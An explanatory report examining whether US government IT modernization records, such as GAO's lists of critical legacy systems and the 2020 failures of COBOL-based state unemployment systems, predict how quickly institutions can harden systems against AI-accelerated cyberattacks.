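# Government IT Modernization Track Records as Evidence of How Fast Institutions Can Harden

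## How could old government computers predict the speed of AI-era hardening?

Government IT modernization is the work of replacing, rewriting or moving old public computer systems so that they run on supported technology. The US Internal Revenue Service, for example, still keeps Americans' tax records in a database it introduced in 1970 (Matthews, 2026, *US has cyber attack time bomb, says ex-White House chief*). Governments have tried for decades to retire such systems, and auditors have recorded what agencies planned, what they spent, and whether and when they finished.

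AI tools help attackers find and use software flaws faster, which leaves defenders less time. Since 2025, several writers on AI and security have predicted that governments will not secure their old computers in time, because they took many years to replace them even when nobody was rushing them. The prediction may well be right, but governments may not defend systems at the same speed as they replace them.

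### Terms

A core system is a computer system that an institution needs to do its main work, such as a tax agency's database of taxpayer accounts. A legacy system is one still in use whose language, hardware or design is outdated or hard to support. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for the US Congress, points to two Treasury systems written in assembly language and COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, and says fewer and fewer people know how to maintain them. Many core systems are legacy systems, but an old program that prints parking permits is a legacy system and not a core one. Theresa Payton, White House chief information officer under George W. Bush, used "legacy" more loosely, telling Matthews that it covers anything more than five years old, which would include a large part of what any agency owns.

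Modernization, in the sense given above, would include a benefits office translating its COBOL payment program into a current language and moving it to new servers. Hardening is any change that makes an institution's systems harder to break into or disrupt, whether or not anyone replaces them. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, gives examples such as access controls, firewall rules, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. A compensating control protects a weak system without fixing it. For example, an agency that cannot patch an old records database might cut it off from the internet and let staff reach it only through one closely watched machine.

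In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases used to predict how long a new case will take. A city can estimate when its tram line will open from how long the last twenty tram lines took, but it will get a different answer if it uses bus lanes instead. In security, an exposure window is the time between attackers gaining a capability and defenders finishing the change that counters it.

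The 2017 breach of Equifax, a US credit reporting company, shows that such a window stays open until the last vulnerable machine is patched or shut down, so the average speed of repair is a poor guide to its length. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) gives the dates. On March 6 the Apache project announced a flaw in Struts, software that Equifax used to build web applications. Equifax began patching at once and finished nearly all of the work in less than a week, but its staff missed one application in an old part of the network. Attackers got in on May 13, and Equifax shut the application down on July 30, 146 days after the announcement.

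### The argument in four premises

1. AI shortens the time attackers need. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects the gap between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation to shrink from weeks to hours, according to eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning*. The premise would be false if defenders used the same tools to remove flaws faster than attackers could use them. The security writer Bruce Schneier explored that hopeful case in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026). In April 2026 Schneier added, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, that AI finds flaws for repair more easily than it finds and exploits them, but that this advantage will probably shrink.

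2. Public institutions must therefore change important systems quickly. This would be false if compensating controls kept attackers away from the old systems, or if an institution could restore its services so fast that a break-in did little harm. Payton's advice to Matthews tends that way: every organization should ask how long it could safely operate without its most critical technology. Quick recovery does nothing for stolen data, however. No backup brings back a copied tax record.

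3. Past modernization shows how fast institutions change such systems. The record looks bad, since agencies had completed only three of the ten replacements that GAO singled out in 2019 when it checked six years later, by the account of the IT contractor CGI (2026). The premise would be false if replacements are the wrong reference class. They may have dragged on for reasons that do not hold up a patch, such as lost knowledge of what the old program does, or simply because no one was in a hurry.

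4. Nothing has yet altered that pace enough to matter. AI is the obvious candidate for proving this false. Nextgov's *Legacy government systems enter the AI era* (2025), a commentary that leans on research by the software company GitLab, puts the gain at years reduced to months. Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, propose to use AI to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030 by rewriting widely used open-source libraries in Rust, a language that prevents a large class of memory errors. That is a proposal, and it concerns shared libraries in languages such as C, where they put the share of vulnerabilities due to memory errors at about 70%. A COBOL payment system presents other difficulties. Emergency money or emergency law could also change the pace.

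If all four premises hold, institutions will finish hardening long after attackers have gained the new capability. This conclusion can still hold if the premises are partly wrong. Suppose an agency needs three months to protect a system, rather than the ten years the replacement record suggested. That is forty times faster, but still too slow if attackers need only hours.

### Four kinds of change

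The word "change" in these premises covers at least four kinds of work, which the argument tends to merge.

The smallest hardening job is changing a setting or applying a patch, the software maker's fix for a known flaw. An administrator can often do this in minutes, although testing the patch on a system that pays pensions takes longer. After evaluating Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) advised organizations to attend to basics like these, including regular updates, access controls, secure configuration and thorough logging.

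Adding a protection across an agency is a bigger job. Multi-factor login for every employee requires a budget, a purchase and some training, but it doesn't change the underlying programs. Stopping a February 2026 attack described by GAO would not have required a new mainframe. A low-skilled intruder used several commercial AI services, and passwords stolen in earlier incidents, to get into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication.

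An agency may also build a new service beside the old one. An unemployment office, for example, might offer a modern online claim form that passes each finished claim to the old mainframe. GovCIO Media reports that agencies increasingly prefer phased modernization to rushed overhauls. A common way to phase the work is to have a new service take over one function at a time. This can improve security, but it can also weaken it, because the new form may give attackers another route to the mainframe.

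Replacing a core system, such as rebuilding a tax agency's taxpayer database from scratch, takes the most work. The agency has to work out everything the old program does, including rules no one wrote down, then move decades of records and switch to the new system without missing a payment.

The argument is weakened because its second and third premises concern different kinds of change. Speed is most clearly needed for patches and agency-wide protections, while the evidence of slowness comes mostly from replacing core systems. It is not obvious that institutions must replace core systems quickly, and their record of replacing them is not evidence of how quickly they can patch.

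A fairly good objection is that old systems can make small changes hard too. Payton told Matthews that some old technology no longer takes security patches, and that organizations may not fully understand how the parts of systems they have extended many times interact. An agency with such systems cannot patch them quickly, however urgent the need, and replacing them may be the only lasting fix. The one application Equifax failed to patch was in a neglected system of this kind. So how well the modernization record predicts the speed of hardening depends on how many core systems are in that condition, and on how well compensating controls protect them until they are replaced.

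### Who has made the argument

An early version appears in the first International AI Safety Report, which a large international group of experts published in January 2025. It describes a transition period in which AI may catch flaws in new code before anyone uses it, while the code already in service predates such tools and much of it has never been checked that way. Defenders must find and patch flaws in that older code while keeping operations going, so they have to test each change carefully, a burden attackers don't share. The report's example is Heartbleed, a flaw that continued to expose systems for weeks after a patch was available because administrators were slow to install it. The report also names two places likely to lag: hospitals, which lack security resources, and electricity substations, where strict rules encourage caution about new technology. Because this argument concerns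 patching and the adoption of defensive AI, it supports the worry about exposure windows without relying on the replacement record. *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats the balance between attack and defense as an open question and warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up offense.

Murphy and Stone supply a mechanism, starting from a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe of what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. At low levels of investment the attacker gains, because the defender has probably not found the flaw that the attacker finds. At high levels the defender gains, because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws and a determined defender can find them all. Murphy and Stone object that many organizations never make that investment. These "trailing-edge organizations", as they call them, rely on legacy software, staff security poorly and patch late.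 They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Trailing-edge organizations have got by partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI reduces the resources needed for each additional attack, which exposes organizations that attackers used to ignore, and it also speeds up the writing of exploits.

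They are mainly about companies, and one half of the mechanism applies less evenly to government than the other. A national tax agency could never count on being overlooked, so cheaper attacks change less for it than for a small town's water office, but faster exploits threaten both. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) extends the point about under-resourced bodies to whole countries that cannot get or afford the best defensive AI.

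By November 2026 the argument had reached the policy press. In *Government tech debt is a national security risk* (2026), Mark Montgomery, a retired US Navy rear admiral, wrote that agencies run three or four generations of systems at once, often without a shared map of how they connect. He added that agencies buy security tools through multiyear procurement, while attackers use AI agents to move before a patch cycle ends. Operating and maintaining existing systems of every kind takes as much as 80% of the more than $100 billion in federal IT spending. Security is only part of that, so Montgomery overstates the case when he says the government spends $80 billion a year simply to keep old systems secure. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Matthews that criminals have the advantage for now because AI is better at finding flaws than at helping to fix them, and that this should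 pass as defensive tools improve.

Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue that public bodies in particular are slow because officials must justify decisions in public, budgets are annual, and civil service rules limit how managers can retrain or move staff. They use the term "speed asymmetry" for the gap between the minutes an employee needs to take up an AI tool and the months or years a governance rule takes. Their study is a typology drawn from existing literature, with no new measurements, and it deals more with government use of AI than with attacks on old systems.

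### Vaintrob's adoption gap and its critics

*The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), an essay on the US federal government's slow adoption of AI, gives the fullest account of where institutional slowness might lead. Private job listings were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left civilian agencies with very little. Vaintrob blames outdated infrastructure, but also scarce technical talent, thin funding, convoluted procurement, burdensome legal requirements, and incentives that punish failed experiments more than they reward successful ones.

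Vaintrob expects the gap to widen because its causes persist and organizations that use AI well gain money and experience that help them use it better. If *C*(*t*) is the capability of the best AI at time *t* and the government runs *L* years behind, the gap is *C*(*t*) − *C*(*t* − *L*). This gap stays the same size if progress is linear but grows if progress accelerates, even if *L* stays constant. A plateau in AI progress would prevent the gap from widening, and making adoption a top national priority might too.

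Two outcomes worry Vaintrob most. In the first, which the essay calls state capacity collapse, the government never catches up and becomes largely ineffective and vulnerable. In the second, it ignores the problem until a crisis and then rushes to adopt advanced AI, with less testing, fewer suppliers to choose from and more powerful systems to control. The second outcome is in tension with the idea that past pace predicts future pace, since it assumes that a shock can make a slow government move fast. In the online discussion that followed, Vaintrob gave the example of a foreign power breaking into federal systems and an embarrassed administration pushing through a fast modernization.

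Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong raised several objections. One commenter argued that governments lack the will to regulate AI, not the competence, and that agencies dependent on AI suppliers would be more reluctant to regulate them. Vaintrob answered that governments need both, and that suppliers can more easily influence an agency with no expertise of its own. The same commenter objected that the essay gives no evidence for its claim that gradual adoption is safer than a late rush. Vaintrob welcomed more analysis but remained fairly confident of the claim. It is plausible, but neither side cited any examples.

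Another reader pointed out that federal agencies rely heavily on contractors, who adopt new tools sooner, and that some parts of government matter far more than others and some are much easier to improve. If so, an average for the whole government is a poor guide to how fast the few most important systems could change. Vaintrob largely agreed and thought contractors were perhaps the most likely way for things to go well. A LessWrong reader was less hopeful about one of the essay's remedies, standby teams of outside experts that agencies could call in during an emergency. The reader argued that agencies would still need to go through the same approvals, purchasing rules and staff training that slow them down now to adopt a team's work, and that this might take as long as building it themselves.

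## What are the aging federal systems, and how fast are they being replaced?

Many of the US government's oldest core systems keep records about people, such as what they earned, what they owe and what an agency should pay them. These systems typically run on mainframes, large central computers built to process huge numbers of records reliably. Programmers wrote much of the code in COBOL or in assembly language, which spells out each instruction for one kind of processor.

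### How an old record system works

In an imaginary pension office with a system from the 1970s, clerks enter changes during the day, such as a new address or a death, and the computer saves them in a file. At night, a scheduled series of programs, called a batch run, does most of the processing. One program sorts the day's changes by pension number. Another reads them alongside the master file, which holds one record per pensioner, and writes a new master file. Other programs then read the new file to produce payments, letters and accounts.

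Each step in a run needs the output of an earlier one, so a failure at 2 a.m. holds up everything after it. Staff also see each account only as it stood after the last run. GAO's Kevin Walsh told a House subcommittee in *Information Technology* (2023) that the lack of a real-time view of accounts is a problem with the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) main file on individual taxpayers.

The master file doesn't label its fields. Every record is a string of characters of the same length, and a program finds the pension amount by counting to the right position. Suppose the original programmers gave the monthly pension five digits, counted in cents, for a maximum of $999.99. If an increase takes some pensions above $1,000, the field needs a sixth digit, and everything after it moves one place to the right.

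| Field | Old positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Pension number | 1–9 | 1–9 |
| Surname | 10–29 | 10–29 |
| Monthly pension, in cents | 30–34 | 30–35 |
| Status (A for active, S for stopped) | 35 | 36 |
| County code | 36–38 | 37–39 |

For someone who receives $850.00 a month, the old file contains 85000 and the new one contains 085000. A program that nobody has updated still reads positions 30 to 34, which now contain 08500, and pays $85.00. It then reads the status from position 35, which now holds the last zero of the pension. The program may not stop with an error, because $85.00 is a valid amount. The office therefore has to change every program that reads the file, including those that use only the county code.

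If all the COBOL programs share one description of the record, programmers can easily correct it once and rebuild the programs. They must still widen every place where a program holds the amount during a calculation, adds it to a total or prints it in a column. Sorting instructions and assembly programs often refer to positions by number, so programmers have to find and correct those references. The bank that receives a copy of the file also needs to know about the new layout. After testing, everything has to switch over on the same night. Much of the world's repair work before the year 2000 was of this kind, because older programs stored years as two digits.

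A programmer in a hurry might leave the old field alone and put the extra digit in spare space at the end of the record. Programs that don't use the amount then need no changes, but anyone who later works on the code has to know that the amount is split between two places. Changes in the law also complicate the code, because each one adds conditions for groups such as widows or people who retired before a certain date. After forty years, the code may be the only complete statement of how the office calculates a pension.

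The Indian Health Service has kept patient records since 1969 in a system written partly in MUMPS, a language developed for hospitals. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2019), a review of federal legacy systems, the service added more than 50 modules over the years and installed the software on hundreds of separate computers, with configurations that came to differ from site to site. The service believed that building a system this way eventually makes a complete redesign necessary.

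### Why agencies keep them

Agencies keep these old systems mainly because they work. Decades of nightly runs have exposed most of the errors that ordinary cases can trigger, and a rewrite would introduce new ones. Mainframe makers also design new machines to run old programs, so an old system often runs on a fairly new computer. In 2019 the Treasury's taxpayer system was 51 years old, but its oldest hardware was only 4 years old. Some old systems are less dependable. GAO notes that in June 2015 a hardware failure in the State Department's legacy systems stopped visa processing for 13 days and left a backlog of 650,000 visas.

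Cost can also favor keeping old systems. The Treasury reported spending $5.5 million a year on operating its taxpayer system and $10.4 million on labor. It estimated that modernization would cost $1.6 billion, about as much as running the old system for a century at that rate, and expected no savings. The IRS, the Treasury bureau responsible for the system, wanted other benefits, such as quicker answers for taxpayers, but these don't help a manager fund the project.

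The Air Force's figures were very different for a COBOL system that tracks aircraft maintenance. It expected annual costs to rise from $21.8 million to about $35 million, and a $12 million modernization to pay for itself in five months. The Air Force has since finished, while the Treasury is still working on a much bigger job, so money may not be the whole explanation.

Upkeep takes about 80% of federal IT spending, but that share includes the upkeep of modern systems, so it is not evidence that old systems use up the money that would replace them. The ten systems that GAO considered most in need of modernization in 2019 together cost about $337 million a year, less than half of 1% of upkeep spending.

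Old systems probably put more strain on staff than on the total budget. The Department of Education had 18 contractors maintaining the COBOL code in two systems, one of which handled more than 20 million student aid applications a year. The Social Security Administration had to rehire retirees to maintain its COBOL code. An agency that wants to replace such a system needs these same people to explain how it works. When the Office of Personnel Management set out to replace an old financial system, two milestones slipped by a year. Walsh attributes the delay partly to too few staff knowing the old system.

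### GAO's two lists

For its 2019 review, GAO asked 24 major agencies to confirm or update their lists of the legacy systems most in need of modernization, usually three each. GAO scored the resulting 65 systems in two rounds. In the first, it gave each system up to ten points for age and ten more if the government had designated it a high-value asset, meaning that a breach could seriously harm the country. Unsupported software and an outdated programming language each added five points, and the agency's own rating of the security risk added one to five. GAO then scored the top 21 on their costs, number of users, potential savings and whether the agency had a plan to modernize them, and named the ten with the highest totals.

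The list was based more on obsolescence and importance than on vulnerability to attack. The Treasury's taxpayer system was included even though the agency rated its security risk moderately low.

By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten legacy systems that GAO had flagged as critical. FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025), a news report on GAO's second review of such systems, named those agencies and gave target dates for several of the other systems.

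| Agency | What the system does | Age in 2019 (years) | Status in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Holds taxpayer data | 51 | Unfinished |
| Health and Human Services | Keeps Indian Health Service patient records | 50 | Due in about ten years |
| Education | Processes student aid applications | 46 | Due September 2025 |
| Social Security Administration | Holds beneficiary records | 45 | Unfinished |
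| Transportation | Holds aircraft and pilot records | 35 | Due 2026 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Supports the agency's other software | 34 | Finished |
| Interior | Controls dams and power plants | 18 | Due August 2027 |
| Small Business Administration | Controls access to applications | 17 | Finished |
| Defense (Air Force) | Tracks aircraft maintenance | 14 | Finished |
| Homeland Security | Connects emergency management sites | 8–11 | No date |

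None of the three finished projects rebuilt a record system from the 1970s or earlier. OPM's plan was mostly new hardware and moves to supported software. The Air Force planned to move its system to the cloud first and convert the COBOL later, as funding allowed, so a system that GAO counts as modernized may still run old code. The four oldest systems on the list, which most resemble the pension office's, were all unfinished.

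In the second review, *Information Technology* (2025), GAO scored 69 systems on 16 attributes and named the 11 with the highest scores. Those 11 were between 23 and 60 years old. Eight used outdated languages, four had unsupported hardware or software, and seven had known security vulnerabilities. The Environmental Protection Agency could not fix the vulnerabilities in its system without modernizing it, and it expected to finish that work in December 2028.

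Walsh said in GAO's podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025) that eight of the 11 systems could not support zero trust, a security design that checks a user's identity at every step instead of only on entry to the network. Agencies must adopt zero trust by 2033. At least one important kind of hardening therefore has to wait until these eight systems are modernized.

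Four of the 11 had appeared in the 2019 review. Judging by their agencies and ages, two (at Interior and at Health and Human Services) were among the original ten, and the other two came from the wider pool of 65. That leaves several of the original ten whose modernization is unfinished but which are not on the 2025 list, so a system's absence from that list does not mean its agency has replaced it.

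### Plans and missed dates

GAO's main remedy is a complete modernization plan, with milestones, a description of the work, and a decision about what will happen to the old system. In 2025, three of the 11 systems had complete plans, six had partial ones, and two, at Defense and Energy, had none, although Defense had already begun modernizing its system. In 2016, GAO recommended that the White House budget office direct agencies to identify systems that needed modernizing. The office never did, so GAO asked Congress to require plans by law. By February 2026, GAO had seen no such legislation.

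A complete plan is useful, but having one has not reliably predicted whether an agency finishes on time. Only Defense and Interior had complete plans in 2019. Interior's project was small, a $4.5 million replacement of a system with 49 users. The department expected to finish in January 2020 but now expects to finish in August 2027, more than seven years later. OPM finished by February 2025, even though GAO still had no evidence of a comprehensive plan in May 2023.

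The Department of Homeland Security also had a complete plan for its system on the 2025 list, with the work due to finish in September 2026. GAO withholds the system's name, but its age and Walsh's mention of biometrics point to IDENT, the department's database for matching fingerprints and faces. The replacement program, HART, began in 2016 and was originally due to deliver its first usable version in 2019. In May 2019 the target was December 2020, 19 months away. In May 2022, according to GAO, it was September 2023, 16 months away, and it later moved to September 2026. On October 12, 2026, Kimery, in *DHS biometric overhaul remains tied to Thales as HART deadline passes* (2026), reported that the deadline had passed and IDENT was still the current system. If IDENT is the system on GAO's list, the department missed the September 2026 date in its plan too.

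HART had seemed to be on track. Biometric Update, a trade publication, quoted GAO as finding that the program was meeting its new schedule goals, which were seven years later than the original ones. Programs at the department commonly revise their goals, so one that is on schedule may still be years behind its original schedule. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 19 major programs with approved goals, for ships and aircraft as well as software. Fifteen had revised their goals at least once, and 18 were meeting their latest goals.

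Other dates on the 2019 list have slipped or looked doubtful as they approached. Transportation officials expected their new aircraft and pilot system to go live in the fall of 2022, but later changed the date to 2026. Education's target was September 2025. In May 2025, the department could not tell GAO the status of its new student aid application system, apparently the replacement for the one on the list, because it had stopped tracking the contract's requirements. Nine of the 25 requirements had been missing in September 2024.

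### Turning the count into a rate

Three of ten systems in the 5.67 years from June 2019 to February 2025 can be turned into a rough annual rate. Assume that each unfinished system has the same chance of completion every year. The share still unfinished after *t* years is then exp(−*λt*), where *λ* is the completion rate. Setting this equal to 0.7 at 5.67 years gives

*λ* = −ln(0.7) / 5.67 ≈ 0.063 a year.

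So agencies finish about 6% of the remaining systems each year. At that rate, the median wait from listing to completion is about 11 years (ln(2) / 0.063), and a newly listed system would have roughly a one in six chance of being finished within three years.

In 2025 agencies planned to finish four of the remaining seven modernizations within a few years. If they do so by mid-2028, they will have completed seven of ten in nine years. Because only three were finished in the first 5.67 years, the halfway point would fall somewhere between about six and nine years. The same formula gives a rate of 0.134 and a median of about five years, which is too short because the formula assumes a constant rate, while completions in this scenario speed up. Earlier dates often slipped, so it would be unwise to plan on all four finishing by mid-2028.

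The 11-year figure is also uncertain because it rests on only ten cases. With three completions out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying share runs from about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to medians from about 57 years down to just under 4. The figure is therefore good evidence that such systems seldom change within a year or two, but it is too imprecise to show how many years they typically take.

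The average may also be too optimistic for the oldest record systems, since none of the four finished. If their true median were 5.67 years, the chance that none would finish is one in 16, assuming the four are independent, so their median is probably longer.

The 11-year estimate is probably too pessimistic for government systems in general, because GAO deliberately chose hard cases. It gave systems points for age and obsolescence, and five more if the agency had no plan to modernize them. The 2019 review also includes five projects that GAO picked from modernizations that agencies considered successful, and these took between about three and four and a half years. In one, the Air Force converted millions of lines of COBOL in a supply system to Java, a newer language, between April 2015 and February 2018. These five cases are biased toward optimism, since GAO left out failures. They are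 also timed from the start of work, whereas the 11-year estimate is timed from when GAO listed a system, and three of the ten agencies had no documented plan at that point. Some of the 11 years therefore passes before much work is under way, and an agency in a hurry might be able to shorten that period.

One project on the 2019 list involved no old code. The Federal Emergency Management Agency, part of Homeland Security, needed to replace the routers, switches and firewalls that connect its sites. Such devices usually last three to five years, and most of these were eight to 11 years old. A security assessment in September 2018 produced 249 findings, 168 of them high or critical risks. The agency did not know exactly how many devices it had, and it planned to replace the 545 that it knew were out of date as money became available. Homeland Security had satisfied GAO's request for a full plan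 by May 2023, yet in early 2025 this was the only one of the ten projects without a completion date. GAO counts only whole projects, so the agency may have replaced many of the worst devices by then. Still, the project remained open for more than five years even though it consisted mostly of buying and installing standard equipment, so difficult old code can't be the only thing that slows hardening.

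## What failed in state unemployment systems in 2020, and was old code to blame?

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs a weekly sum while they look for new ones. Each US state runs its own program under federal rules, so the country has more than 50 separate core systems doing much the same work. In the spring of 2020 the pandemic overloaded them all at once. States had to change their systems immediately, and some systems were much older than others, so the episode provides evidence of how fast institutions can move under pressure and how much old code slows them down.

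### The surge and the new programs

The federal government declared an emergency on March 13, 2020. The following week, new unemployment claims broke the weekly record of 695,000, in data going back to 1967, and they stayed above it for the rest of 2020, as the economist Navarrete shows in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (2026). Workers filed more than 43 million claims in 14 weeks, compared with fewer than 6 million in the first 14 weeks of the Great Recession, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Administrative Failures Plague State Unemployment Insurance Programs*. New Jersey's new claims rose from about 7,900 in the first week of March to nearly 214,000 a week by the end of the month, WPG Talk Radio reported in *How NJ Cleaned Up its Unemployment Mess Since COVID* (2023).

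While the claims were arriving, Congress passed the CARES Act, which gave states three new programs to run. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2021) audited how states ran them, and CBS News reported the average times.

| Program | What states had to add | Average time to first payment |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation | $600 a week for every claimant, until the end of July | 25 days |
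| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Benefits for gig workers, the self-employed and others who normally don't qualify | 38 days |
| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation | 13 more weeks for people whose benefits had run out | 50 days |

Every state had trouble with at least one of the three. The auditors rightly called a 50-day wait unreasonable for people with rent to pay, but 50 days is very quick compared with the decade or more that agencies take to replace a core system. States with code from the 1970s added whole new programs to it within weeks, so the time it takes to replace a system is a poor guide to how fast an institution can change one it keeps.

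Some of these changes were crude. New York made self-employed people apply for regular benefits and get rejected before they could apply for the new ones. Other states told applicants to ignore automatic messages that they were ineligible.

### How a claim becomes a payment

A worker files a claim online, by phone or occasionally in person. The state first checks whether the worker earned enough during a set period before losing the job. It then checks with the former employer why the job ended. If the worker qualifies, the state sets a weekly benefit. To be paid, the worker must confirm every week or two that they are still out of work and report any earnings. Staff must examine any claim that the computer rejects.

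In 2020 this process failed at several points. Websites crashed and phone lines jammed, so many people could not file. Some states assigned filing days by the first letter of a person's surname. In some, workers who forgot a password had to wait for a new one in the mail. A survey cited by the Century Foundation, a think tank, found that for every ten people who managed to file, another three or four tried and could not get through, and two more did not try because it was too difficult.

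Claims also piled up after people had filed them. Before the pandemic, Wisconsin's COBOL system, which has about 8.6 million lines of code, rejected 50,000 to 100,000 claims a year. In 2020 it rejected more than 250,000. The unit that examined them grew from 16 people to 140, a much faster increase than in the rejections themselves. Navarrete attributes this to the new federal programs making each case more complicated. In June the state was still processing claims from March.

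Too few people knew how to change the programs. In April 2020, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, appealed for COBOL programmers at a press conference, according to Marketplace's *As federal unemployment benefits end, many states’ UI systems remain janky* (2021). Colorado had relied on a single programmer to maintain its system.

### Why the supplement was a flat $600

The limits of state computers also shaped the law. Many in Congress would have preferred to replace a set share of each worker's lost wages. Navarrete learned from Wendell Primus, an adviser to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, that Congress settled on a flat sum because states could not have programmed anything more precise without long delays. NPR reported the same reason in *State unemployment agencies could take months to adapt to White House proposal* (2020), a story carried by WHYY. Lawmakers chose $600 because, added to the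 average state benefit, it roughly equaled the average worker's lost pay.

Suppose a worker had earned $500 a week and qualified for a state benefit of $250. With the flat $600 supplement, the worker received $850, or 170% of the old wage. If the law had aimed to replace 70% of wages, the worker would have received a total of $350, including a supplement of $100. The state would have had to look up each claimant's wage and calculate a separate supplement, whereas the flat sum let it add the same amount to every payment. But the flat sum also meant that the median recipient got more from unemployment insurance than from their previous job.

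In July 2020 the White House proposed replacing the flat $600 supplement with benefits equal to about 70% of lost wages. The association of state workforce agencies told Congress that most states would need eight to 20 weeks to make the change. The Labor Department had warned in May that states would find it "exceedingly difficult if not impossible", partly because they would struggle to get the necessary income data. Even the flat $600 had taken some states a month to implement, according to the Times Republican's *GOP’s jobless benefit plan could mean delays, states warn* (2020). Nobody tested the eight-to-20-week estimate, because the next supplement was a flat $300. The state agencies had good reason to ask for extra time, but their explanation of the difficulty agrees with those given by the Labor Department and the House adviser.

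### Navarrete's comparison

Navarrete's study is the most careful attempt to measure what the old systems cost. It uses COBOL as a proxy for an unmodernized benefit system. All 50 states once used the language, and 28 still did in 2020. Navarrete classified the states using emails to officials, news reports and information from the association of workforce agencies. The Bipartisan Policy Center counted only 12 COBOL states during the pandemic, so classifying them is evidently not simple. But Navarrete's results hold up under the association's own classification of outdated systems, which would reclassify only Alabama and Nebraska.

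The study measures spending on credit and debit cards, from a data set covering about 10% of all US card spending. For each state and day, it compares spending with the same time in 2019 and then with January 2020. The question is how much further spending fell in COBOL states than in the others after March 13. Navarrete answers it with a two-way fixed-effects model, which in its preferred form is

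*Y*ᵢₜ = *β*(*Post*ₜ × *COBOL*ᵢ) + *γ*(*Post*ₜ × *R*ᵢ) + *φ*ₜ + *ψ*ᵢ + *α* + *ε*ᵢₜ.

Here *Y* is relative spending in state *i* on day *t*. *Post* is 1 from March 13 on and 0 before, *COBOL* is 1 in the 28 COBOL states, and *R* is the Republican share of the state's 2016 presidential vote. The term *ψ* removes lasting differences between states, and *φ* removes whatever affected all states on the same day, such as national news about the virus. *α* is a constant, and *ε* is what remains unexplained. If spending fell by 12 points in COBOL states and by 9 in otherwise similar states, *β* would be −3.

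The model includes the vote share because COBOL states lean Democratic and their residents were more cautious about the virus, which would have cut their spending regardless of what happened to their benefits. The gap is 4.1 percentage points without the vote share and 2.8 with it, and the 2.8 figure is Navarrete's main result. Adding case and death rates doesn't change it. Adding measures of poverty, education, city living, benefit levels and dependence on restaurants and hotels brings it to 2.6, and adding the unemployment rate brings it to 2.4.

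The size of the gap is uncertain, with a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 5.4 points. Navarrete also assigned the COBOL label to 28 states at random, 1,000 times. Compared with those random results, the real result was significant at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%.

Navarrete converts the gap into dollars by multiplying it by COBOL states' annual spending in categories usually paid for by card, and by the fraction of the year covered. An earlier version, *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2024), covered March 13 to December 31, or 0.8 of a year, and estimated a GDP loss of $105 billion. The May 2026 draft covers only the roughly 121 days when the $600 supplement was in force, about a third of a year, and estimates a loss of at least $40 billion. The 2.8-point estimate stayed the same, and scaling the older figure to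 the shorter period gives about $44 billion, so the change of dates explains nearly all of the difference.

Navarrete compares the $40 billion loss with the cost of modernizing all 28 systems, which the study estimates at less than $500 million based on a Wisconsin contract worth up to $16.5 million. That estimate is probably too low. GAO later looked at six states whose projects were estimated to cost $35 million to $85 million each, according to Nextgov's *States need federal standards for tech used in unemployment programs, GAO says* (2023). At those prices, 28 systems would cost between $1 billion and $2.4 billion, which is still cheap compared with the loss, provided that the new systems work.

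### How much of the failure was the code?

Payment records suggest that COBOL explains only a small part of the delays, because late payments also rose sharply in states that didn't use it. Before the pandemic, fewer than 2.5% of claims took more than 70 days to pay, in both COBOL states and others. From June to December 2020, that share averaged 18.7% across states. It rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in the others, or by as much as 4.0 points more with further controls.

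The difference in delays also seems too small to produce a 2.8-point difference in spending. Even if a fifth of all workers were claiming benefits, four more late payments per hundred claims would affect less than 1% of the workforce. Navarrete points out that the records leave out the time people spent trying to file, the separate program for gig workers, and anyone who gave up. People who go without benefits also spend less at local businesses, which then cut their own spending. In April 2020, the number of people receiving a first payment was about 36 times its 2019 level in modernized states and 32 times in COBOL states. This may mean that more people in COBOL states gave up, though Navarrete treats it as only suggestive.

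Some of the spending gap may have nothing to do with benefits. The gap reached 4.4 points 11 weeks after the emergency declaration and was still 2.4 points at the end of the year, when many people had received their back pay. It could have lasted because local economies were damaged, or because people in COBOL states kept staying home more, if the 2016 vote doesn't fully account for differences in caution. The evidence by income is mixed. Consistent with the benefits explanation, spending fell further in COBOL states among middle-income people, with no clear gap among the richest quarter, who seldom lost their jobs. But there was also no clear gap among the poorest quarter, though the estimate for that group is imprecise. Differences in other federal aid are an unlikely cause, since business loans, stimulus checks and food assistance per person were similar in both groups of states.

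The age of a state's system was only loosely related to its performance. Florida had moved off COBOL but had processed only 4% of claims by mid-April. A 2019 audit had listed 17 major problems with its system, and some analysts suspected that the state had made claiming difficult on purpose. New York's system used technology from the 1970s and 1980s, but CBS News reported that self-employed workers there waited an average of 10 days for their first payment, compared with 38 nationally.

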